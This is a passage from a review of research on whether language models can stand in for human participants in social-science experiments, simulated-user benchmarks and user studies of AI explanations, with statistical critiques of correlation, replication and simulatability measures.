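*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on 70 preregistered survey experiments with nationally representative American samples. The researchers gave the model descriptions of hypothetical respondents and each experiment's messages and questions, and asked how those people would respond. They then predicted treatment effects by comparing the average simulated responses across conditions. Across 476 effects from 105,165 participants, the predicted and real effects had a correlation of 0.85, as good as or better than human forecasters achieved. *Nature* published a revised version in 2026, with Ashokkumar as first author, 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The correlation was again strong, and accuracy was similar to that of pooled human forecasts.

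The predicted effect sizes were much less accurate. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology who wrote a commentary on the *Nature* paper, notes that GPT-4's predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. Correlation doesn't measure this kind of error. If four treatments move people by 0, 1, 2 and 4 points and a model predicts 1, 3, 5 and 9, the correlation is a perfect 1, although the model more than doubles every real effect and predicts one where there was none.

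Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested the model on 606 effects from 15 megastudies, which are large experiments that compare many treatments at once. The correlations were lower, though still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters. A study comparing several explanation formats resembles a megastudy more than a varied archive of 70 experiments, where part of the task is to tell topics with strong effects from those with weak ones. So 0.85 probably overstates how well a model would rank explanations.

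Matching human forecasters doesn't show that GPT-4 responds to messages as participants do. A psychologist can predict that a message will persuade people without being persuaded by it, and GPT-4 may have done something similar by drawing on what it had learned about persuasion. Its forecasts are still good enough for choosing which messages to test. According to Bickley, combining them with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone. Accuracy was also somewhat higher for white and Republican samples, so the average doesn't apply equally to every group.

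### Significant results where people showed none

Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, tested whether published findings reappear when models take the place of participants. They reran 156 psychology and management experiments with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. In each experiment, participants read an invented scenario and responded to it. The models reproduced 73% to 81% of main effects and 46% to 63% of interactions. The rates were significantly lower for studies on race, gender and ethics.

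*Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024) tested generated participants on 133 published findings about the effects of media. They reproduced 84 of 111 main effects (76%) but only 6 of 22 interactions (27%). Interactions are also harder to replicate with people, because testing them takes more data, so the gap is not purely a failure of the models. Even so, generated participants provide much weaker evidence of how an effect varies than of its average size.

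A high replication rate isn't clear evidence of human-like behaviour either. When researchers repeat published social-science experiments with new people, only about half of the findings hold up by most measures, and the effects usually shrink. Cui and colleagues found that models instead produced effects about two to three times as large as the published ones. Where the original study found no significant effect, the models produced a significant one in 68% to 83% of cases.

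Given these figures, a significant result from a model is by itself almost no evidence that an intervention works on people. Suppose researchers try 100 interventions, half of which work on people. If the model gives a significant result 76% of the time whether or not the intervention works (a rate inside both ranges), it flags 38 that work and 38 that don't, which is no better than chance. The models may do a little better than this, because some of the original studies may have missed real effects, and Cui and colleagues suggest that the models' cleaner data could help reveal them.

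Variance collapse can produce both problems, even when the model gets the difference between the averages right. Researchers usually divide that difference by the standard deviation:

d = (mean with treatment − mean without) / standard deviation.

Halving the standard deviation doubles d. The test for significance depends on d as well. With n people in each of two groups, the test statistic is approximately

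t = d × √(n/2),

and a value beyond about 2 counts as significant. With 200 people per group and a negligible d of 0.05, t is 0.5. If a stand-in has the same difference in averages but a quarter of the human standard deviation, d becomes 0.2 and t becomes 2.0. Generating more respondents raises t further at almost no cost.

Li gave a similar explanation in *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study*, Tsinghua University's feature on the project. Li said that calling one model repeatedly is essentially questioning the same participant, so differences within groups are small. Differences between groups were also larger, Li added, which correcting the standard deviation would not fix. Low sampling temperatures also narrowed the spread of answers and inflated the effects in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025).

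That paper also contains the best evidence against the pessimistic reading. It used 14 studies from Many Labs 2, a project in which many laboratories repeated well-known psychology experiments. Models seldom reproduced the findings that had failed to replicate with people, and they reproduced some of those that had replicated. If this held generally, models could help researchers decide which findings to retest. But 14 studies is a small sample, and the Many Labs 2 results were public long before these models were trained.

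Success also depends on the task. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) compares 11 models on nine laboratory experiments in operations management, counting an experiment as replicated only if a model confirmed both of its hypotheses at the 0.01 significance level. The best models replicated nearly all nine, but nearly every model failed at least once, most often on an experiment about how waiting time affects what consumers buy. Models that confirmed the hypotheses did not necessarily give answers that were distributed like people's.

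### Could the models have read the results?

Published experiments are probably in the training data, and a model trained on a paper can reproduce its finding without responding to the experimental materials. *Large Language Models* (2024), which sets out an econometric framework for using models in research, therefore treats performance on entirely new designs as the key test. The 156 experiments that Cui and colleagues used came from the published literature of the previous decade, so memory could explain the replication rates. But memory does not easily explain the cases where the models produced significant effects and the published result was null.

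Ashokkumar and colleagues had a better check, because many of their experiments were still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended. Correlations remained high for studies that nobody had published or posted by then, which is good evidence against simple recall of results. It is weaker evidence that the model can predict unfamiliar kinds of experiment, since a new study of political messages still resembles hundreds of old ones.

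*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) argues that models can't simulate people in scenarios too far beyond their training data. Studies of AI explanations could involve such scenarios, because far less has been written about how a nurse reacts to a heat map over an X-ray than about how Americans react to a tax proposal.

Training on experimental data may somewhat widen the range of studies in which models can predict human responses. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, assembled 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. Fine-tuning brought their best model's predictions 36% closer to the human response distributions in studies it had not seen. However, those studies were social-science experiments from the same collection, not user studies of AI systems.

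### Wording and order

People's answers to a survey can shift with the wording of a question or the order of its options. Wording is then a treatment like any other, and a model standing in for people has to change its answers when they do, and only then.

Models often fail the second requirement, as two Claude models did when Chen and colleagues reversed the answer options. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* found that the labels on the options also affect models' answers. *Large Language Models* cites similar sensitivity to prompts in economic reasoning tasks. There is less evidence on whether models share the biases that wording produces in people. A model whose answers shift when the options are reordered may still not reproduce a human order effect, because its answers may shift on different questions, in the opposite direction or by a different amount.

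Such sensitivities can be mistaken for treatment effects. In a study of explanations, the treatment condition usually adds a paragraph to the prompt, which makes it longer and moves the question further down. A model could respond to either change rather than to the explanation itself. One control adds an equally long paragraph with no useful content, and another reverses the answer options. If such harmless changes shift the model's answers by 5 points but not people's, researchers can't tell whether a 4-point effect comes from the explanation.

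Researchers also adapt materials to suit the model. According to Tsinghua University, when ChatGPT handled familiar social concepts poorly or gave identical answers on every run, Cui's team tailored the materials, added explanations and set constraints to simulate diverse populations. That may be reasonable for an experiment on workplace fairness, but if an experiment tests whether readers understand a text, rewriting the text until the participant understands it removes what the researchers wanted to measure.

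Rewording the prompt does not change some responses. Even when told to ignore social norms, the models tended to choose ethically "safe" answers. This would be a problem for an oversight study of how people react to biased or offensive outputs.

### Talking to an assistant

So far the participant has responded to fixed materials. In a conversation, each reaction also changes what comes next, so small differences can build up. Two teams tested this on τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents. A language model normally plays a user with a goal, such as returning an order, and the agent has to achieve that goal by using a database and following company policy. An automatic check compares the final database with the correct one.

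Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced that model with 451 people. Three separate groups covered the same 165 airline and retail tasks, and each person played the customer described in the instructions. The team then ran 31 simulated users on the same tasks with the same agent, GPT-5.2.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the tasks with people. With most of the general-purpose simulators it did better, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable ones. The simulated customers made its job easier by giving more information at the start and going along with its mistakes. GPT-4o's behaviour as a customer differed from people's in several ways:

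| Share of user turns | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to a new approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Zhou and colleagues combined six measures of similarity (four of behaviour, one of task outcomes and one of ratings) into an index from 0 to 100. The groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Generally more capable models were not reliably closer to people. Four models trained specifically to imitate users or human behaviour scored lower than DeepSeek-V3.1, from 46.9 to 67.2.

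After each conversation, the participant rated the agent. Models then rated the same conversations from transcripts, without having taken part in them. GPT-5.1 overrated how human-like the agent was by 55% of the length of the scale, and its overall score was too high by 18%. It was also more willing than people to use the agent again. But it was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task, so its bias was towards rating the experience as pleasant rather than praising the agent in general.

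The success rates need some caution because the automatic check's results often differed from the human users' judgements. The users judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. The 14-point gap between people and the most favourable simulators therefore measures success as the benchmark defines it, which is only loosely related to what customers would count as success.

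### Which users the simulators resemble

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 in most groups. The American groups differed by age and by dialect, with white speakers of Standard American English compared to Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). GPT-4o was the agent throughout.

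The team first ran the retail tasks five times with GPT-4o as the simulated user, then chose three tasks at each possible success rate, from 0% to 100% in steps of 20. Each participant did four of these 18 tasks. For each level of difficulty i, the team compared the agent's success with people and with the simulator, and averaged the gaps:

calibration gap = Σ wᵢ × |human successᵢ − simulated successᵢ|,

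where wᵢ is the share of human conversations at that level. (This is a gap in the agent's success rate, whereas the calibration errors above are gaps in average responses.)

With American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time. The simulated average over the six levels is 50% by construction, so the overall results differ by 4.8 percentage points. The calibration gap was larger, at 15.1 points, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in the overall averages. On tasks where the agent always failed with the simulator, it succeeded with 30.8% of people, and on tasks with 60% simulated success, it succeeded with 39.0%.

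Some of this would happen even with a perfect simulator, because five runs are a noisy measure of difficulty. An agent that completes a task 20% of the time will fail it five times in a row with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so some tasks in the 0% group were probably easier than they looked. Noise does not explain the shortfall in the 60% group as easily. The agent's success rate with this simulator was 67.8% across all 115 retail tasks, so noise in the selection should, if anything, have raised the human result above 60%.

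The fit also differed between groups, even though every group drew on the same 18 tasks. These are the results for participants aged 18 to 34:

| Group | Calibration gap (points) | Agent's success |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| US, AAVE | 18.9 | 41.0% |

The agent's success differed significantly between the American dialects, and the gap grew with age, but the differences between countries were not statistically significant. Among people over 55, the agent succeeded with 52.1% of Standard American English speakers and 33.4% of AAVE speakers, although there were only 22 AAVE speakers in this age group. Tests with a simulated user would have missed this disparity.

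The simulator was also misleading about why conversations failed. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failures with simulated users and 45 with people, and blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the first group and 24.5% of the second. Users caused 62.2% of the failures with people, often because they misunderstood the instructions or only partly followed them. A developer relying on simulations would work on the agent's execution and might never notice how easily people misunderstand the agent.

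Changing the simulator doesn't reliably fix the mismatch with real users. Across all the retail tasks, the same agent's success rate rose from 67.0% to 75.9% when a different Claude model played the user. Seshadri and colleagues narrowed the gap for some badly matched groups by telling the simulator to be less polite. A persona prompt that Zhou and colleagues based on their own findings made some behaviours more human, but GPT-5-mini's similarity index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

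### When the reaction is the result

The τ-bench studies used the user's behaviour to test the agent, but in studies of trust, frustration, reliance or belief change after a debate, researchers want to measure the reaction itself.

Reliance means acting on a system's advice, which is worrying when the advice is wrong. Suppose people follow wrong advice 60% of the time, and an explanation reduces this to 40%. A model that can already answer the questions correctly might follow wrong advice only 5% of the time without the explanation, so the explanation could lower its reliance by at most 5 points. An overly cooperative model might follow wrong advice 95% of the time with or without the explanation. Using either model in place of people would make a useful explanation look nearly useless.

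If a model inflates trust ratings by the same amount in every condition, the errors cancel when the conditions are compared. Zhou and colleagues compared ratings of only one agent, so their results can't show whether the inflation is constant. High ratings also leave little room for an increase. If people's trust rises from 3 to 4 on a five-point scale and the model's rating starts at 4.6, the model's rating can rise by at most 0.4.

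The evidence on frustration is weaker than the examples of angry customers suggest. Zhou and colleagues counted emotional and accusatory words over whole conversations, not only after the agent made a mistake. GPT-5.1 scored 88.1 on these measures, not far below the 93.5 that groups of people scored when compared with one another. But similar word counts don't show that the same events upset people and models. The participants were also playing a role, and someone who has really lost the price of a flight may be less patient than someone pretending to. A direct test would have the agent make the same mistake in a random half of its conversations with people and with models, then compare how much the mistake changed each group's behaviour.

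## Repeating user studies of explanations with models

The most direct way to test whether models can stand in for people in research on AI explanations is to repeat a published user study with models as the participants and see whether the conclusions are the same. Researchers first did this with algorithms they trained for the purpose, and later with language models.

### Trained algorithmic users

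Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, proposed simulated evaluations, or SimEvals, to help researchers decide which explanations to test on people. A SimEval has three steps:

1. The researcher builds a dataset of questions from the planned study. Each item contains what a participant would see, such as a data point and an explanation, together with the correct answer.
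2. The researcher trains a machine-learning model, called the agent, on some of these items.
3. The agent answers new items. Its accuracy measures how much the explanation reveals about the correct answer.

The team compared agents with the people in Hase and Bansal's study and with 20 new participants for each type of explanation. In one of the new studies, participants had to say whether a system's output would go up if a particular feature of the input increased. One group saw explanations from LIME, another from SHAP (which also scores each feature's contribution), and a third from a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate effect for each feature. A fourth group saw no explanation.

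| Explanation | Agent's accuracy | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| None | 60.3% | 48.6% |

The agents correctly identified LIME as the only useful explanation. They ranked the other three conditions in the reverse of the human order, which lowers the rank correlation to 0.2. This low correlation matters little here, because the differences among those three in the human data were not statistically significant.

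The team also used SimEvals to help design a study on detecting a fault in a system's training data. The agent was right 84% of the time with SHAP explanations of 10 data points and 99.8% of the time with 100. The team therefore showed people plots summarising 1,000 data points.

The agents were far more accurate than people, partly because some participants never learned how to use the LIME explanations. Chen, Johnson and colleagues warn that small differences between agents may not carry over to people, and they meant SimEvals to inform user studies, not replace them. Unlike these agents, a language model can fill in a questionnaire about whether an explanation was helpful, and it needs no training on the task.

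### Counterfactual and causal explanations

*How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* (Celar and Byrne, 2023) compared two ways of explaining the same decision. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have changed the decision (Zoe would have been over the limit if she had drunk more). A causal explanation gives the reason for it (Zoe was under the limit because she drank little). In the first experiment, some of the 177 participants saw decisions on a familiar subject, the alcohol limit for driving. The others saw the same cases with technical labels, presented as decisions about whether chemicals were safe to handle.

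Participants first rated the helpfulness of 16 explanations. They then predicted the system's decisions in 16 new cases, without explanations, and rated their confidence in each prediction. For each measure, the researchers tested the effect of explanation type, the effect of familiarity, and whether the two interacted:

| Measure | Explanation type | Familiarity | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
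| Helpfulness | Counterfactual higher | Familiar higher | None |
| Prediction accuracy | No difference | Familiar higher | None |
| Confidence | No difference | Familiar higher | None |

Bombassei De Bona and colleagues gave the same tasks to seven models and ran the same nine tests. Qwen 2 72B and GPT-4o mini came closest to the human results, matching six each. Qwen 2 72B matched all three results for prediction accuracy and three of the six for helpfulness and confidence. All seven models did best on prediction and worst on confidence. The large Qwen model matched more results than the small one, but the large Llama model matched fewer than the small one.

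Matching the human findings in six of nine tests is a weak result, because five of the nine human tests found no significant effect. A model that ignored the explanations and gave the same answers in every condition would match those five.

But new human participants might not match all nine results either. Celar and Byrne's second experiment began with the same rating task and 173 new people. This time, the preference for counterfactual explanations fell just short of significance (p = 0.068). Scored the same way, the second group matched two of the first group's three helpfulness results.

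Memory and sampling both affected the models' results. With memory, the prompt included the earlier cases and the model's own answers. Without it, the model answered each question separately, though it still received the 16 explained cases as examples before making predictions. Models with memory generally agreed better with people, but their agreement varied more from test to test.

The team also tried counting either each run or the average of several runs as one participant. Averaging increased agreement in 11 of 14 cases and left it unchanged in the other three. But averaging also removes random variation that real participants have, so better agreement doesn't mean the simulated individuals are more realistic.

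This was a single study of two similar types of explanation, and its materials and results may have been in the models' training data. The answers from GPT-4o mini, one of the two best models, also only partly met the assumptions of the statistical tests.

### Five studies and fourteen models

Kenny and colleagues ran a much broader test with 14 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.8 Opus. They adapted five human studies, each with a different purpose for the explanations:

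- **Model improvement.** In *EXMOS* (2024), Bhattacharya and colleagues asked healthcare professionals to improve a prediction model by changing its training data. Participants saw explanations of the data, of the model, or of both. Accuracy after retraining was highest with both and lowest with explanations of the model alone. In the adaptation, each language model made five attempts to improve a diabetes classifier, and the best attempt counted.
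- **Teaching.** Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, an earlier version of the study that Kenny and colleagues used, taught 127 people to predict an app's decisions about the alcohol limit. Participants were right 63.6% of the time with counterfactual explanations, 61.4% with causal ones and 59.0% in a control group that saw only the decisions. The language models learned an invented subject from five examples and answered 300 questions per condition.
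- **Reliance.** People judged whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They were most accurate when they had an AI system's advice and similar past cases, less accurate with no advice, and least accurate with advice and a list of influential features. The models made the same kind of judgment, and their accuracy was the measure.
- **Engagement.** People rated how likely they were to see a recommended film, from 1 to 7. The models did the same for six versions of the recommendation, one of them without an explanation.
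- **Recourse.** People imagined that a bank had rejected their loan application and rated their willingness to make changes that would reverse the decision. The models rated 200 such plans.

| Study | Conditions ranked | Mean correlation | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 6 | 0.76 | 0.41 to 0.90 |
| Teaching | 3 | 0.71 | −0.50 to 1.00 |
| Reliance | 3 | 0.67 | 0.50 to 1.00 |
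| Model improvement | 3 | 0.57 | −0.50 to 1.00 |
| Recourse | (200 plans) | 0.51 | 0.15 to 0.76 |

The mean across all models and studies was 0.65. GPT-5 mini had the highest average (0.88) and Gemma 3 27B the lowest (0.31).

The recourse figures are correlations between the size of the proposed changes and the model's willingness to make them. A positive figure means the model preferred smaller changes, not that it agreed with a human ranking. A model whose willingness depended only on size would score close to 1. But size was only moderately correlated with willingness in the human study, so that model would probably be less like people than one that scored 0.5.

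Two Claude models, 4.6 Sonnet and 4.8 Opus, each had a correlation of −0.50 with the human results on model improvement. With three conditions, this means they got only one of the three pairwise comparisons right. To find out why, Kenny and colleagues had another language model label errors in the fourth attempt of each of 420 runs. In 13.3% of its attempts, Claude 4.8 Opus contradicted the figures it had been given. o4-mini did so in 40% and still reproduced the human order perfectly, so misread figures don't explain the failure.

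The coarseness of the task as a measure may be part of the problem. The classifier's accuracy was measured on 116 test cases, so a single case changed it by almost 0.9 percentage points. Of the 40 fourth attempts that improved on the previous best, 19 did so by one case. The 95% intervals for both Claude models also run from −1 to about 0.5, so it isn't clear that they would fail the same way again.

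This makes a model's average score a fragile basis for choosing a stand-in, because one noisy ranking can greatly change the model's place in the table. Claude 4.8 Opus ranked the conditions perfectly in the teaching and reliance studies, but its average was 0.61. If it had also ranked the three model-improvement conditions correctly, its average would have been 0.91, the highest of any model.

### When a model preserves the human order

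The condition that Kenny and colleagues give for preserving a ranking follows from the earlier formula for treatment effects. With human means Hᵢ and Hⱼ and calibration errors eᵢ and eⱼ for explanations i and j, the gap between the model's means is

model gap = (Hᵢ − Hⱼ) + (eᵢ − eⱼ).

If people do better with explanation i, the model's gap is certain to be positive too when

|eᵢ − eⱼ| < Hᵢ − Hⱼ.

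The errors can then remove only part of the human gap. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because errors of any size that favour explanation i widen the gap rather than reverse it.

In the teaching study, the neighbouring conditions are only 2.4 and 2.2 points apart, and 2.2 points is fewer than seven questions on a test of 300. A model might be right 81.4% of the time with causal explanations, 20 points more often than people. It would then reproduce the full human order only if its accuracy exceeded theirs by less than 22.4 points in the control condition and by more than 17.8 points with counterfactual explanations. If causal explanations raised a model's accuracy by 3 points less than they raise people's, the model would do worse with them than in the control condition.

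The differences measured in humans are also uncertain. Warren and colleagues found a significant difference in accuracy only between counterfactual explanations and the control (p = 0.003). Causal explanations did not differ significantly from counterfactual ones (p = 0.245) or from the control (p = 0.186), although a trend test across all three conditions supported the order.

Even if the published averages were exactly right, a new study of the same size would reproduce the full order only about 80% to 90% of the time. The lower figure uses the reported standard deviations, and the higher one uses the noise implied by the significance tests. The order also depends on the measure. Participants were least satisfied with causal explanations, which ranked second for accuracy.

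Kenny and colleagues treat the human order as fixed, so a model that puts causal explanations slightly above counterfactual ones gets a correlation of 0.5, even though there was no clear difference between the two in the human study. They calculate their 95% intervals by bootstrapping, repeatedly drawing random samples from the model's responses and recalculating the correlation. The intervals therefore show how much the result might change with another set of model responses, but not with another group of people. GPT-5's interval for teaching runs from 1.00 to 1.00, but it leaves out the uncertainty in the human order, which more model responses can't reduce.

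### How much the correlations show

Three of the five studies rank only three conditions, so good scores are easy to get by luck. Spearman's correlation for three conditions is 1 − D/4, where D is the sum of the squared differences between the human and model ranks. If people rank the conditions A, B, C, the six possible model rankings score as follows:

| Model's order | D | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
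| A, B, C | 0 | 1 |
| A, C, B | 2 | 0.5 |
| B, A, C | 2 | 0.5 |
| B, C, A | 6 | −0.5 |
| C, A, B | 6 | −0.5 |
| C, B, A | 8 | −1 |

The 14 models produced 42 correlations in these three studies, of which 39 were positive, including 18 that were perfect. Random orders would give about 21 positive correlations, including 7 perfect ones, because a random order gives a positive correlation half the time and a perfect one a sixth of the time.

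These 42 results are much weaker evidence than 42 independent results, which would be overwhelming. The models learned from similar data, saw the same materials, and were compared with the same three human rankings. If they all behaved alike, there would be only three separate results, and three random orders would all correlate positively with the human ones one time in eight. The models did differ from one another, so the evidence is stronger than three results would provide.

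Ranking conditions by how much information they provide, with a coin toss when that doesn't settle the order, also does well on two of these studies. In the teaching study, this rule puts both types of explanation above the control. In the model-improvement study, it puts the combined explanations first. Its expected correlation is 0.75 in each study, compared with averages of 0.71 and 0.57 for the models.

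The adapted teaching task may have contributed to this pattern, because the counterfactual condition gave the models five extra labelled examples. Extra examples should help almost any system that learns from them, whether or not it resembles a person.

The reliance study is better evidence. People did worse with advice and a list of influential features than with no advice, so the same rule would give an expected correlation of zero. No model had a negative correlation in this study, and the average was 0.67.

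In the engagement study, people rated one explanation far lower than the other five conditions, giving it 3.94 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.93 to 5.25 for the others. A model that recognised only the worst explanation and ordered the other conditions at random would have an expected correlation of about 0.43. The models averaged 0.76, which suggests that they also picked up some of the smaller differences.

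One obvious difference can produce a high rank correlation even when a model gets the more interesting effects wrong. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, used open models to repeat a study in which 50 people saw the beginning of an AI system's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. Across the 15 combinations of five subject areas and three levels of expressed certainty, Qwen2.5 72B's reliance rates had a rank correlation of 0.87 with people's. But the rates were wrong by 30.9 percentage points on average, and the differences between subject areas by 19.6.

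People rely more on answers that sound certain, and a rule based only on the human average for each level of certainty had a correlation of 0.94. For the differences between subjects, Wang and Hu compared the models with two baselines:

| Source of the estimate | Average error in differences between subjects |
|---|---|
| Repeating the study with as many people (calculated) | 3.5 points |
| Assuming no difference between subjects | 4.6 points |
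| Mistral Small, the best model in the main comparison | 8.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 19.6 points |

A researcher interested in how subjects differ would have been better off assuming no difference than using any of the models in that comparison, though newer models might do better.

### Changes to the original studies

Kenny and colleagues could not rerun most of the human studies exactly. They rebuilt the reliance cases from published descriptions and used a German credit dataset for recourse because the original materials were unavailable. The engagement study used 21 explanations, but its paper describes only six in enough detail to reuse. If the model's results differ from people's, the cause could therefore be the altered task rather than the model.

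The changes also help, because a model can't recall the answers to an invented teaching task. The researchers also checked for recall by asking GPT-4o for the published film ratings, and its answers correlated only weakly with the real ones (0.21). This makes recall a less likely explanation for the engagement results, though it doesn't rule out recall by the other models.

They also left two analyses out of the main results. One was the second part of the reliance study, in which participants identified people's professions from short biographies. The models were so accurate without help that explanations could improve their performance only slightly. The other was a recourse measure that counted the changes in a plan, which the researchers dropped because it treated small and large changes alike. Both reasons are sensible, and the appendix reports both sets of results. But the researchers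 made at least the second decision after the fact, so the overall mean of 0.65 may look somewhat better than it should.

### The case for using models alongside people

Kenny and colleagues say their method should complement user tests, not replace them. They argue that it works best for explanations that differ in kind and have large effects on people. Across 26 pairs of conditions from four of the studies, more models reproduced the human order when the human difference was larger (a correlation of 0.54). Many pairs share a condition, so they are not 26 separate tests, but the pattern is what we would expect from the rank-preservation condition.

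The difficulty is that a researcher with a new explanation doesn't yet know how large the human difference is. A large gap between the model's averages can't answer that question, since calibration errors may have produced it. Kenny and colleagues recommend estimating the likely human effect where possible, for example from earlier user tests. They also suggest the following:

- Include a condition with no explanation.
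- Avoid tasks that the model can already do well without help.
- Compare models from different families, and average over several wordings of the prompt.
- Start with about 100 responses, and collect more if the order is still unclear.

With 100 responses, the models recovered 93.4% of the comparisons they made with the full data. This figure measures how stable a model's own ranking is, not how often it matches people's. Small changes in wording seem to matter little, at least for GPT-5 mini in the teaching task, where replacing a few words with synonyms changed its most common answer in 2 of 150 cases.

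This approach could help a team with ten very different explanation methods decide which three to test on people. It would be much less useful for choosing between two versions of a counterfactual explanation. People's results with the two versions could easily differ by less than 2.2 points, a difference that Warren and colleagues couldn't distinguish from chance with 127 participants.

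## Predicting a system's behaviour from its explanation

Researchers increasingly use language models as the readers in tests of simulatability, and a few studies have compared them with people.

### Counterfactual simulatability

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) measured counterfactual simulatability, which is how well a model's explanation lets people infer its answers to related questions. Suppose a model answers yes to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader will expect it to answer yes to "Can penguins fly?" If the model answers no, its explanation has misled the reader, even though that answer is correct.

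Their main measure is precision:

precision = (1/|C*|) × Σ 1[h(x′) = o(x′)], summed over the follow-up questions x′ in C*.

C* is the set of follow-up questions for which the explanation allows a prediction, h(x′) is the reader's prediction for question x′, and o(x′) is the model's real answer. Each match scores 1, each mismatch scores 0, and precision is the average score. If an explanation allows predictions on eight of ten follow-up questions and six of those predictions match, precision is 6/8, or 75%.

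GPT-4 gave a misleading explanation when it wrote that a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca because people in Morocco seldom eat pork, but then answered that pork belly would not be hard to find there. On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that take several steps of reasoning, its explanations had a precision of 81.1% when they came before the answer and 83.9% when they came after. Precision was almost unrelated to how plausible people found the explanations (correlation about 0.01).

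However, precision has no baseline. A reader might have predicted just as many answers correctly without the explanation, so later studies ask for predictions both with and without it.

### GPT-4 as a reader in 2023

Human predictions are expensive, so Chen, Zhong and colleagues checked whether models could make them instead. They used StrategyQA and a set of preference data, in which the explained model picks the more helpful of two replies to a post. These are the average values of Cohen's kappa:

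| Pair of readers | StrategyQA | Preference data |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.504 | 0.265 |
| A person and GPT-4 | 0.486 | 0.296 |
| A person and GPT-3.5 | 0.339 | 0.058 |

The team concluded that GPT-4 could approximate human readers and used it as the only reader for the preference data. People continued to make the StrategyQA predictions.

Matching the agreement between people is a low bar when people often disagree. Suppose that yes and no are equally common, and that each person independently gives the consensus answer with probability c. Then

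kappa between two people = (2c − 1)²,

kappa between a person and the consensus = 2c − 1.

For the preference data, a kappa of 0.265 between people implies that c is about 0.76. A reader who always gave the consensus answer would have a kappa of about 0.51 with each person, well above GPT-4's 0.296. Under the same assumptions, GPT-4 gave the consensus answer about 79% of the time, slightly more often than one person but less often than a majority vote of three people would (85%). On StrategyQA, the figures are about 84% for GPT-4 and 85% for one person. (Readers could also say that they couldn't tell, so these numbers are rough.)

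GPT-4 was therefore about as useful as one more annotator. That doesn't make it a substitute for a panel, because independent human errors tend to cancel out as more people are added, while asking GPT-4 again mostly repeats its errors. Kappa also doesn't measure where GPT-4's errors fall, so they could be concentrated on the explanations that mislead people.

The human readers had also passed a qualification test, and their instructions were to predict only what followed logically from the model's answer and explanation, using their own knowledge to fill gaps. GPT-4's agreement with them shows that it could apply the same rules about as consistently, but ordinary users also guess from habit and general impressions.

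### Longer outputs and concept explanations

*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) splits each explanation into small units, such as "mentions the key event", because nobody can predict a whole news summary word for word. Annotators checked whether each unit applied to a new article and whether the model's summary of that article contained it. Precision is the share of an explanation's units that appear in the new output. GPT-4 Turbo's precision was 0.81 to 0.89 for news summaries and 0.51 to 0.59 for medical suggestions.

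GPT-4 Turbo also did the annotators' job. Its average kappa with people was 0.61 for news and 0.65 for medicine, compared with 0.54 and 0.74 between two people. But the job was to check whether a piece of information was present in a text, not to predict anything, so the result supports using models for the checking but is little evidence of whether they form the same expectations as people.

Other researchers use models as readers of concept explanations, which describe a classifier's internal computations in terms of concepts that people can recognise. A system that guesses occupations from biographies might have a concept that responds to words about teeth and dentistry. (Tests of how well a description captures a single feature inside a network are closely related.) Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, gave their readers three phases:

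1. The reader gets a description of the task and, in some versions, a list of the concepts that matter for each class.
2. The reader studies examples with the classifier's predictions, sometimes with the concepts behind each one.
3. The reader predicts the classifier's output on new texts, without explanations.

*Post-hoc Unsupervised Concept-based Explanation for Language* (2025) used GPT-4o mini to work through 24,560 experimental settings for about $7, which no human study could approach. GPT-4o mini and two Gemini models ranked the concept-extraction methods in similar orders, and all three put the same method first. The paper acknowledges that there is no proof people would rank them similarly. Its abstract makes the stronger claim that models effectively simulate human assessments, but the evidence it gives is that the rankings were consistent.

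When the real class names were visible, explanations made no clear difference to GPT-4o mini's accuracy in predicting the classifier's outputs. ConSim therefore replaced names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0", and explanations then helped. In their 2026 follow-up, Poché and colleagues showed that this fix creates another problem. They tested a fake explanation that only named the class behind each label, and it beat every real concept method. It contained nothing about how the classifier worked, but readers who knew which label meant "surgeon" could classify the biographies on their own.

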